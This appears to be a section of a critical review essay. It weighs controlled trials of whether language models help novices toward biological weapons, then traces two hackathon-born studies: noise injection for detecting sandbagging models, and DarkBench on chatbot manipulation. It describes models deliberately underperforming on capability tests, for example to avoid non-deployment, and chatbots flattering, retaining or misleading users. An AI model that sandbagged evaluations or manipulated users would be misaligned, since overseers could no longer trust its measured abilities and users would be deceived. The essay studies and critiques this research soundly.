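
In June 2023, Soice and colleagues forecast that language models would put pandemic-class agents within wide reach. The forecast combines three claims, so no single trial could test all of it, but researchers have since run controlled trials on parts of it. So far, the trials give little support to the claim that 2023 chatbots helped novices more than a web search did, a good deal to the claim that models can supply expert-level knowledge, and very little to the claim that novices can turn such help into success in a laboratory.

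### The chatbots of 2023

The RAND trial by Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot. It used models from the summer of 2023, when the MIT exercise was weeks old. Experts scored the plans of 15 teams, and the p-value for the difference was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were not all novices, and some struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

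OpenAI ran a larger trial and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On ten-point scales, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and it concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

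The classroom exercise had raised fears about people without training, but in OpenAI's trial the students gained less than the biologists. The biologists also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to late 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, presented at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They argued that anyone who says AI raises biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness, and concluded that the language models then available posed no immediate risk. The co-authors included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who disagree about how much evidence AI policy requires,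 so they agreed at least that the existing evidence was poor.

The review's conclusion about current models was soon out of date. In May 2025, a month before the conference, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. One reason for the safeguards was a trial in which people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic reported the ratio without a significance test.

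### Expert-level knowledge

The best evidence on knowledge comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues published in February 2026. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants working with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those working without models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. The ten participants from outside the sciences alternated between the two conditions, and the 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience each worked under only one.

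Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, they scored 28%, against 5% for novices without models and 22% for experts. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41%, against 10% for novices without models and 31% for experts. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with models. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these figures do not show how an expert with a model would compare.

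Models working alone often beat novices who used them, so the novices were getting only part of what the models could provide. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the assisted novices' score.

Models gave no advantage on only one set, a long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the published paper that the task was based on, and participants without models scored 58%, while those with models scored 53%. The researchers suspect that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search. If so, some of the models' advantage on other sets came from finding the right source, as one would expect from 1a3orn's principle of substitution. But the team had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

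The abstract overstates one result. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, and some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The study is also not fully independent of the claim it tests, since seven of its 19 authors were at SecureBio, where some of the classroom exercise's researchers worked.

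Better answers do not necessarily lead to better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Amazon and outside specialists ran on an unnamed model before its release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experts who did not know which plans had been made with the model's help rated 19% of the assisted biology plans as expert-level or better, but the researchers found no material uplift in biology compared with ordinary web search.

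To count as "material", a gain had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one they had written without the model. A model that helped with only one of these tasks would not qualify, so the result does not rule out some help. The test could detect uplift, because gains on radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model and retested it.

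### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them laboratory safety and how to use language models, but nothing about the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

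Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of those with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80% to 63%, but excluding the rest weakens random assignment's protection against differences between the groups. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

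Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Earlier laboratory trials were very small. Gupta and colleagues list one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and one by Romero-Severson and colleagues with ten, whose results tended to favour the group with AI. According to METR (2026), the trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

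### What the ranges mean

Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A ratio of 1 would mean that models made no difference. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

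The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when few answers are right, but the gap grows as more are. If the novices without models had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant a score of about 81% with models, only 1.6 times as accurate. Gupta and colleagues repeat 4.16 as the increase in accuracy and credit the study to Sanjeev Arora, who is not one of its authors.

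In the laboratory trial, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's plain-language account of the trial it ran, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes among the people with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

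The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The most quoted figure from the trial is a 1.42-fold gain. Hong and colleagues calculated it after seeing the main results, by pooling all five tasks in one statistical model, and it estimates the effect on a typical task of this kind. It shows a gain even though the main result was lower for people with models, because they did better on four of the five tasks. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, given the data and the assumptions in the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The probability that the ratio is above 1 is 85.5%. It is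 fair to call the result "not statistically significant", but it would be wrong to say "no effect", because the data favour a modest benefit, though they make a very large one unlikely.

The lower end of one study's interval (2.63) almost meets the upper end of the other's (2.62) by coincidence. This shows neither agreement nor conflict between the studies, because one ratio concerns the odds of answering a question correctly and the other concerns the rate of finishing a physical task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing uplift estimates across such different kinds of study and recommends measuring information-gathering, planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

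### Why so few novices succeeded

One explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a job and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another in the participants' notebooks and chat logs. It examined a task that began with choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

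In the original analysis, 56 of the participants with access to models had requested the correct materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the obstacle was poor manual skill. However, many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, some of them wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% among the original 56. Bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures.

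People who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so the reanalysis can't show that the others would have succeeded at the same rate with better advice. It still weakens the reassuring reading of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models might find a larger effect.

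Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The low success rates in both groups count against this somewhat, since most participants failed at basic skills over eight weeks, but a patient person could take longer and get help. Nobody yet knows how well a model's scores on written tests predict its usefulness in the lab. *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026) announces a grant to study this question.

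### Developers' tests of newer models

Most of the evidence on models released after mid-2025 is in system cards, documents in which AI companies describe a model's abilities and risks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists who had doctoral-level training. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements are about people with training or resources, whereas the 2023 claim was about novices.

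Anthropic is less certain about people with only a basic technical education. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it says it is hard to be confident whether a model can significantly help them make and use a known weapon, and that it "conservatively" assumes that it can when setting safeguards. Biology experts who tried the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. These scores are opinions, and there was no comparison group. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in the laboratory trial also had trouble catching errors.

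In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either Beam, its new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Comparing the two is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it can't establish Reflection's conclusion that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The Gopal study's comparison of two versions of Llama 2 had the same limitation. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small, with one extreme result, and that the difference was not statistically significant. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

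| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams | Web search | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Web search | Accuracy out of 10 | +0.88 and +0.25, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Web search | Written and computer tasks | About 5% to over 17% correct, significant |
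| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Web search | Three laboratory tasks | 6.6% to 5.2% completed, not significant |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 33 trained biologists | Web search | Virology planning | 0.37 to 0.64, significant |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 people with some biology | Web search | Attack plans | No material uplift |
| Reflection, 2026 | A small group of novices | Another AI model | Attack plans | No significant difference |

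### When a claim comes true later

By 2026, models could give novices much better answers than the web alone could, which nobody had shown for the chatbots of 2023. It is debatable whether this means the original claim holds.

The claim has arguably held up, because it was a forecast and people usually judge forecasts by what happens. Soice and colleagues expected later models to do more than the ones they tested, and within three years they were right about knowledge. The NSCEB staff's reassuring 2024 paper gave readers less warning of this. The exercise was poor evidence for the forecast, but that does not make the forecast wrong, and the forecast did not depend entirely on the exercise. The member of the Gopal team who described language models as cheap expert tutors gave a reason that did not rely on a hackathon and that fits the results of Zhang and colleagues rather well.

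One argument against the forecast is that it said dangerous agents would become widely accessible, and a good score on a virology test falls far short of showing this. The only large laboratory trial found no significant increase in completed work. The exercise also contributed nothing to the forecast's success, since the models of 2026 would be just as capable if the students had learned nothing in their hour.

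The forecast also had no date. Models keep improving, so almost any claim that they "will" be able to do something has a good chance of coming true eventually, and until then its defenders can say it is too early to judge. Giving full credit for such forecasts rewards people for making many of them. By contrast, experts and experienced forecasters gave numerical predictions for the laboratory trial. They expected 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively, so both predictions were too high.

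Trials of models released in 2026 cannot prove that the NSCEB staff were wrong about 2024 models, or show that 2023 chatbots helped novices more than a search engine did.

The stronger case is that the claim did not survive, though this does not mean it was false. There is no good evidence for the claim about 2023 chatbots, and there probably never will be, because those models were superseded long ago. The claim about knowledge is now well supported for written work by studies that did not use the classroom exercise's data. The claim about laboratory success is still open, and the models that researchers have tested most thoroughly are more than a year old. A policy writer who wants to say that AI gives novices expert-level answers can cite the trial of 57 people, with its date and models, instead of the classroom exercise.

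## Two projects that went on to major conferences

The trials of novices began well after the classroom exercise and collected new data. In two other sprint projects, some of the people who started the work at a hackathon continued it for a year or more and published it at a leading machine learning conference. One project produced a method for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. The other produced DarkBench, a set of prompts for measuring how often chatbots manipulate their users. The extra time made both experiments much larger, but both published abstracts still claim more than the experiments established.

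### Adding noise to a model

In June 2024, Apart Research and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, held the Deception Detection Hackathon. It had 189 participants and 21 final entries. Cam Tice, then a recent biology graduate, and four teammates took on a problem in testing models for dangerous abilities. A model that hides an ability would score like a model without it. A developer who wants to avoid regulation could make a model hide an ability, or a model might do so without being told to. One of the teammates, Nathan Helm-Burger, had already co-written the Gopal study of Llama 2.

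The team's idea was to add small random amounts to a language model's weights and see how its score changed. This noise normally makes a model worse. A sandbagging model, however, has an ability and also something that suppresses it, such as an instruction it is following. If the noise disrupts the suppression before it ruins the ability, the score goes up, so a clear rise suggests that the model can do more than it first showed.

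In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to each of a model's weights, then give the altered model the same test as the original. They do this at 100 strengths of noise, five times at each strength with different random numbers, which makes 500 altered copies. The improvement ratio is the best score of any copy divided by the score of the unaltered model. A model that scores 40% without noise and 60% at its best with noise has a ratio of 1.5.

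The best of 500 scores will usually be a little above the original score by luck, so even an honest model tends to have a ratio slightly above 1. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, average ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging models. The gap between the two ranges is small, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model would have only one ratio and no honest copy of the model to compare it with.

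The ratio of 10.29 is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a multiple-choice science test of Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The researchers had told the model that the future of humanity depended on its getting most of the answers wrong. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio that high means the model started below 10%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. An evaluator would have noticed that without adding noise. Models that aim for a believable score are harder to detect. Llama 3 8B, which the team told to get about three-quarters of its answers wrong, had a ratio of 1.97 on the same test.

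### From two models to eight

The organisers described the project in a LessWrong post about the hackathon's eight best entries. They wrote that sandbagging models consistently improved under noise, although the team had tested only two models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-small. They also said several of the top projects were already being developed further, in the kind of longer programme Apart runs after its hackathons.

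According to an update in the comments, the method also worked on a model trained to underperform, but noise did not yet recover the model's full ability, so the team was developing the method as a warning sign rather than a way to measure what a model could do. One reader asked why the noise should be added to the model's weights, when adding it to the model's inputs or history would depend less on how the model was built.

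The next version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, was a poster at a workshop on AI agents at NeurIPS 2024. Three people had joined the original five, including Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter, who had earlier helped define sandbagging and show that models can do it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues explained the idea more cautiously than the organisers had, writing that underperformance "may add a level of complexity" and so be less stable under noise. They still concluded that the method could tell sandbagging models from others.

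The first preprint followed in December 2024, and the third version a year later, when the work also appeared in the main NeurIPS conference.

| | Hackathon, June 2024 | First preprint, December 2024 | Third preprint, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two | Six, the largest with 70 billion weights | Eight, adding DeepSeek Math 7B and Mistral Large |
| Main tests | An early demonstration | Multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, school science and hazardous knowledge | The same, plus GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
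| Cause of the underperformance | Instructions | Instructions or training | Instructions, training, or a note the model found during the task |

Tice and colleagues estimated that the computing for an early version of the preprint required 150 hours on a single processor, worth about $450. The $400 in credits that Apart normally gives each hackathon team would nearly have paid for it. The time mattered more, because the work would have taken one processor about three times the length of a 48-hour event.

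The longer study also included controls that a weekend team could easily skip. The prompts that told models to underperform were longer than the ordinary ones, which might have affected the result. The team therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one number, the percentage of questions the model should get right. Noise still raised the scores of the models told to do badly. In the third version, the team corrected its significance tests for the number of comparisons, and every comparison based on repeated runs remained significant. The results for the two largest models came from single runs, so they have no significance tests.

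The wording changed less predictably. In the early preprint, Tice and colleagues reported that their classifier, a small program that uses a model's ratio to label it as honest or sandbagging, identified every model correctly in the prompt-length check. In the third version they give a more informative figure, 96.2% accuracy on models the classifier had not been trained on. A simpler classifier reached 86.7%. In that version's introduction, they write that noise will "sometimes" disrupt sandbagging and that scores "frequently" rise. But in the abstract they published at NeurIPS, they call the pattern "a reliable, model-agnostic signal".

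That abstract also says that noise brought out the "full performance" of Mistral Large, a much stronger claim than the 2024 update, which said the method could not yet do this. The new claim comes from an experiment in which the researchers asked the model to do its best on mathematics problems after reading a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It answered about two-thirds of 30 questions correctly, and its best score with noise was 100%.

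That rise is unlikely to be due to luck. A model with a two-thirds chance on each question would get all 30 right about five times in a million, and the researchers tried hundreds of altered copies at most. They also ran a good control, in which the note said that the model would not be deployed if it did badly, and the ratio was only 1.08. Even so, the result comes from one model in one staged situation, and the researchers had ensured that it saw the note before every question. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they "only have one case study".

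Ten people wrote the final paper, including Fabien Roger of Anthropic and Clement Neo, whose earlier hackathon work on GPT-2 had been popular on LessWrong. A longer author list, a year of revision and two rounds of selection gave the claim far better support than it had in June 2024. The conference reviewers accepted the word "reliable" in the abstract, but it is less clear what they contributed, because the paper does not distinguish changes they requested from changes the team would have made anyway.

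### Attempts to repeat the noise result

A participant in ARENA's London course repeated the main experiment as a capstone project and described it in *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*. The participant used a small Qwen model and 350 questions from GSM8K, neither of which was in the preprint at the time, and told the model to be much less capable than normal. The participant tried ten random seeds (the starting values that determine the random numbers) and five strengths of noise, and the sandbagging model's score rose for some seeds but not others. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score and more of the same noise raised it.

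This fits the original method, since Tice and colleagues try five sets of random numbers, or seeds, and keep the best result. If three seeds in ten reveal the hidden ability, at least one of five will do so about 83% of the time. But each additional seed gives a model with no hidden ability another chance at a lucky score. Anyone using the method has to decide before looking at the results how many seeds to try, or they can keep going until almost any model looks suspicious.

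In the capstone project, the Qwen model usually underperformed by skipping its working and just stating an answer. Across all the altered copies, accuracy was closely correlated with how often the model did this. When the score rose, the noise had probably made the model stop following the instruction to do badly and start reasoning again. That counts as recovering a hidden ability, but someone reading the answers could have seen the problem without a new technique. The participant was not fully certain that the code reused the same noise at each strength, and recommended that anyone extending the project check this.

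*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method after its main exercise and judged it unreliable for telling sandbagging models from honest ones. It came out in the same month as the version of the preprint that calls the signal reliable. Work outside the original team has now supported the claim that noise can raise a sandbagging model's score, but not the stronger claim that this makes a dependable detector.

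### Where DarkBench came from

DarkBench began as work done in sprints, not just through contacts that Apart Research made there. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) thank Apart for organising the sprints "where this work originated from", and two earlier projects show how it developed.

The first, *Seemingly Human* (Park, Lu and Kran, 2024), was an entry in a 2024 hackathon on security among AI agents. It looked for dark patterns in ChatGPT. The term comes from web design, where it describes tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. Park and colleagues took 500 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and had an AI model check each one for nine problems, such as encouraging people to disclose private information. They also sent the users' messages to two other versions of OpenAI's models and had the replies checked the same way. They read some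 of the conversations themselves and found that "a few seem to be mis-annotated", but did not count how many.

Esben Kran, who wrote the report, had founded Apart Research, which ran the event. The organisers sensibly barred him and Angela Lu, whose company had sponsored the computing, from judging the entry or sharing in any prize. DarkBench is weak evidence of what newcomers can achieve in a weekend, because Kran already had an organisation, contacts and a reason to continue.

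In *Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs*, Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar then replaced the shared conversations with 392 questions written to provoke dark patterns. They put the questions to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet and had each model score both sets of answers. Jord Nguyen and Akash Kundu were also on a team that won an honourable mention at the Deception Detection Hackathon for a test of deception based on the party game Werewolf. Five of DarkBench's six authors had worked on one of the two earlier dark-pattern projects.

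Switching from real conversations to written questions gave the researchers more control, because every model was tested on the same questions. But the later percentages measure how models respond to questions designed to provoke failures, while those from the first project describe real conversations that people chose to share.

### Six patterns and three scorers

DarkBench has 660 prompts. The researchers wrote some of them, used language models to generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour:

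- **Brand bias:** making the chatbot's own company or products look better.
- **User retention:** trying to create a sense of friendship with the user.
- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly untruthful to reinforce what the user believes.
- **Anthropomorphism:** answering as if the chatbot were a person.
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous or misleading material on request.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it.

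Some of these are more clearly manipulative than others. A chatbot that writes a harmful essay may endanger people, but it is doing what the user asked. In the user-retention prompts, users say they are lonely and want a friend, so a model can fail by being kind to them.

Kran and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt from each of 14 models, 9,240 answers in all. They then gave every answer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with a written definition of each pattern, and asked for a yes or no. The most quoted result, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases, is based on GPT-4o's scores alone. The other two models' scores, given in the appendix, are lower.

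| Scorer | All patterns | Brand bias | Sneaking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 15% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 19% | 66% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 29% | 79% | 13% |

The researchers also had three people check 1,680 of the answers, and reported how well each AI scorer agreed with them. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For harmful generation, kappa was at least 0.90 for every scorer. For brand bias, it was only moderate, between 0.44 and 0.49, and GPT-4o's kappa for sneaking was 0.42.

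The paper does not report the human rates, but its agreement figures allow rough estimates. People found a dark pattern in about 35% of the answers they checked, brand bias in about 14%, and sneaking in slightly more than half. GPT-4o flagged nearly every answer that people flagged, along with many that they did not. Human checkers had passed more than half of the answers it marked for brand bias. Of the three overall figures, the 48% that became the headline is the furthest from the human judgments, and Claude's 32% is the closest.

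DarkBench's comparisons between models are more dependable than its percentages. All three scorers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rates among the highest. DarkBench could therefore have helped a reader choose between those models in 2024, whichever scorer they trusted.

By the time of publication, the project had three scorers and models from five companies, up from one of each at the hackathon and two of each in the second project. It had also added a systematic check by people, which the hackathon entry lacked. Reviewers may have prompted some of these changes. Kran and colleagues thank them for their feedback, and one passage, which begins by acknowledging "the validity of concerns regarding potential annotator bias", reads like a reply to a reviewer. The analysis that follows found that Gemini was relatively lenient towards Google's own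 models on brand bias. Still, the reviewers missed a simple inconsistency between the text, which lists Llama 3 8B among the models, and the results table, which has Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its place.

### Whether anyone designed the bias

The reviewers also let through a much larger claim. Kran and colleagues say in the abstract, which was published unchanged in the conference proceedings, that they found that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". This is a claim about what people at AI companies intended, but the experiment recorded only what the companies' models wrote.

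A model might favour its maker because it was instructed or trained to promote the company's products, because it learned more about them in training, or because they really were the best available. The scorers had to decide whether an answer made the chatbot's company look better "in any way", but not whether the answer was accurate.

This creates a problem for the comparison between companies. Claude 3 Opus ranked OpenAI's GPT-4 first when asked about the best chatbots, and Kran and colleagues print this as an example of good behaviour. The same list from GPT-4 could count as brand bias. If every model in 2024 had honestly ranked OpenAI first, only OpenAI's models would have looked biased. The results are consistent with this. The three GPT-4 models showed brand bias in 49% to 64% of cases by GPT-4o's scoring, the highest rates of all, while the two models from Mistral, a smaller French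 company, showed it in 1% and 8%.

A fairer test would prompt every model about every company and check whether each model rates its own maker more highly than the other models do. Researchers could also tell a model that a different company had made it and see whether its preference changed. That would show whether the model favours whichever company it is told made it, but not whether anyone intended it to. Evidence of intent would have to come from training instructions, internal documents or the hidden prompts that companies add to their chatbots. Kran and colleagues list those prompts among the things they could not test.

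Elsewhere, DarkBench is more careful. It describes dark patterns under adversarial prompting as "expected behavior" and suggests only that the rates "may correspond" with a company's values and policies. The idea of intent goes back to the hackathon, where Park and colleagues asked their AI scorer whether ChatGPT's performance was "intentionally limited" to save money and whether its replies were "intentionally brief". No one could determine either by reading a conversation. DarkBench dropped both questions, which improved the research, but the assumption of intent reappeared in its abstract.

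### Press and policy

ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, selected DarkBench for an oral presentation, which most accepted papers do not receive. Press interest grew in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users and agree with them indiscriminately. VentureBeat's article *Darkness rising* centred on that episode and an interview with Kran. It reported that DarkBench had begun in a series of hackathons, whereas most coverage of the classroom exercise left out that project's origins.

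The article handled the results less well, making three claims that the paper's main table contradicts. It reported that GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy, but GPT-4o's rate is 16%, above the average of 13%, and Claude 3 Opus has the lowest at 1%. GPT-4o did not have the lowest rate under any of the three scorers. VentureBeat also wrote that Claude Opus did best in every category, but it showed user retention in 84% of cases, worse than average. The article also said that Meta's models "consistently favored Llama", but the one Meta model in the table showed brand bias in 26% of cases, slightly less than the average model.

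The article also credited DarkBench with separating hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake, from "strategic manipulation". The benchmark cannot do this, or show that a behavior was designed, because it does not measure why a model gave an answer.

Apart's own publicity also widened the claim. The abstract says that "some" models favour their makers' products. A notice for a later talk by Kran, Apart Research's *HackTalk*, says the talk covers how leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google favour their makers' products. The notice omits "some", so its claim includes Mistral, whose two models hardly favoured its products at all.

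That talk was part of the January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, so a finding that began in sprints was now being taught at a new one. A weekend event in Zürich, *Dark Patterns AI Hackathon*, also took its theme from the DarkBench paper and drew 28 people. New teams may find the benchmark's faults, but they are also likely to adopt its categories and scoring method, and results produced with the same method can agree because they contain the same errors.

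According to Apart Research, DarkBench also led to an invitation for Kran to give technical assistance to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The subject was relevant because the Act prohibits some manipulative techniques. An adviser can explain a study's limits in person, but this kind of influence is harder to trace than a citation because outsiders don't know which findings came up or how Kran described them. The invitation suggests that officials wanted Kran's expertise, but it doesn't show that they checked the 48% figure.

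### DarkBench+

A separate team, mostly at China People's Police University, has since built a larger version, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, covering ten kinds of behaviour, and tested nearly 40 newer models. They clearly improved the scoring by taking a majority vote of three AI models on each answer, so a single strict scorer could no longer set the headline figure. Human experts checked a sample equal to about 23% of the dataset.

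The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. DarkBench had reported 48%, but its models, prompts, categories and scoring were all different, so the lower rates don't mean that chatbots became much less manipulative. Liu and colleagues also left out answers in which a model refused for safety reasons, which would tend to raise their rates.

The results for individual patterns are more informative. User retention was again very common, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, compared with 77% in DarkBench. Two teams using different prompts and mostly different models found that chatbots readily act as friends when users ask them to. Anthropomorphism fell from 35% to between 2% and 4%. Newer models may be less likely to claim human experiences, but some of the fall could come from the scoring, because the original scorers had disagreed about this pattern too, with rates from 18%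 to 40%.

Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that earlier research "confirmed the prevalence" of dark patterns, and cite the 48% figure without mentioning that it came from one of three scorers. They mention that the prompts were adversarial, which makes their citation more careful than many accounts of the classroom exercise. They also read intent into text, as in DarkBench. One of their new categories, sophistry, applies when a reasoning model "deliberately" uses faulty logic, but their scorers, like those in the original hackathon project, could judge only the model's words.

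## How often sprint claims survive

It is unknown what share of claims from AI safety sprints survive, meaning that a later independent test supports them as worded. Nobody appears to have published an audit that follows a full set of sprint reports to later tests. The noise-injection project and DarkBench are easy to follow because both became conference papers, but most sprint reports do not.

The closest existing work does not measure how often sprint claims survive. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes an effort to repeat AI safety papers, giving priority to those that other research depends on and those that seem unlikely to replicate. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but papers chosen because they look doubtful will probably fail more often than the rest of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers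 but left out forum posts and most preprints, where sprint findings usually appear. Yixiong counted the solid entries at Georgia Tech by judging their quality, without retesting them.

In the LessWrong thread *zroe1's Shortform*, zroe1 reports that a safety paper with over 100 upvotes was "mostly false" and got its nice-looking statistics from a very specific evaluation setup. One reader replied that they would probably give at least $100,000 that year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers. The complaint may well be right, but it concerns one paper that zroe1 happened to be working with, so it can't show how common the problem is. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), independent replications are uncommon across AI, and alignment research should make them the default.

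### Apart Research's reports and papers

Apart Research has 22 peer-reviewed publications and had counted 485 hackathon reports by November 2025. The ratio of these figures, 4.5%, measures neither the share of sprint reports that were published nor the share whose claims survived.

Apart attributes the 22 publications to its 105 fellows, not to the reports, and a fellow's paper need not continue a hackathon project. One paper can also draw on several projects, as DarkBench did. Some reports may have led to papers outside the 22, since Apart lists work by its alumni separately. Teams that submitted reports in the autumn of 2025 had little time to publish. The number of papers depends on how many people Apart can support, and Apart was turning away qualified applicants for lack of money. With twice the staff, it might have produced many more papers from the same reports.

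An accurate publication rate would still not show how many claims survive, because acceptance at a conference does not confirm a claim. A follow-up paper showing that the original finding was wrong would also count as a publication. Even if each of the 22 papers came from a different report and confirmed its claim, we would not know how many of the claims in the other 463 reports were true.

### Comparison: hackathon software

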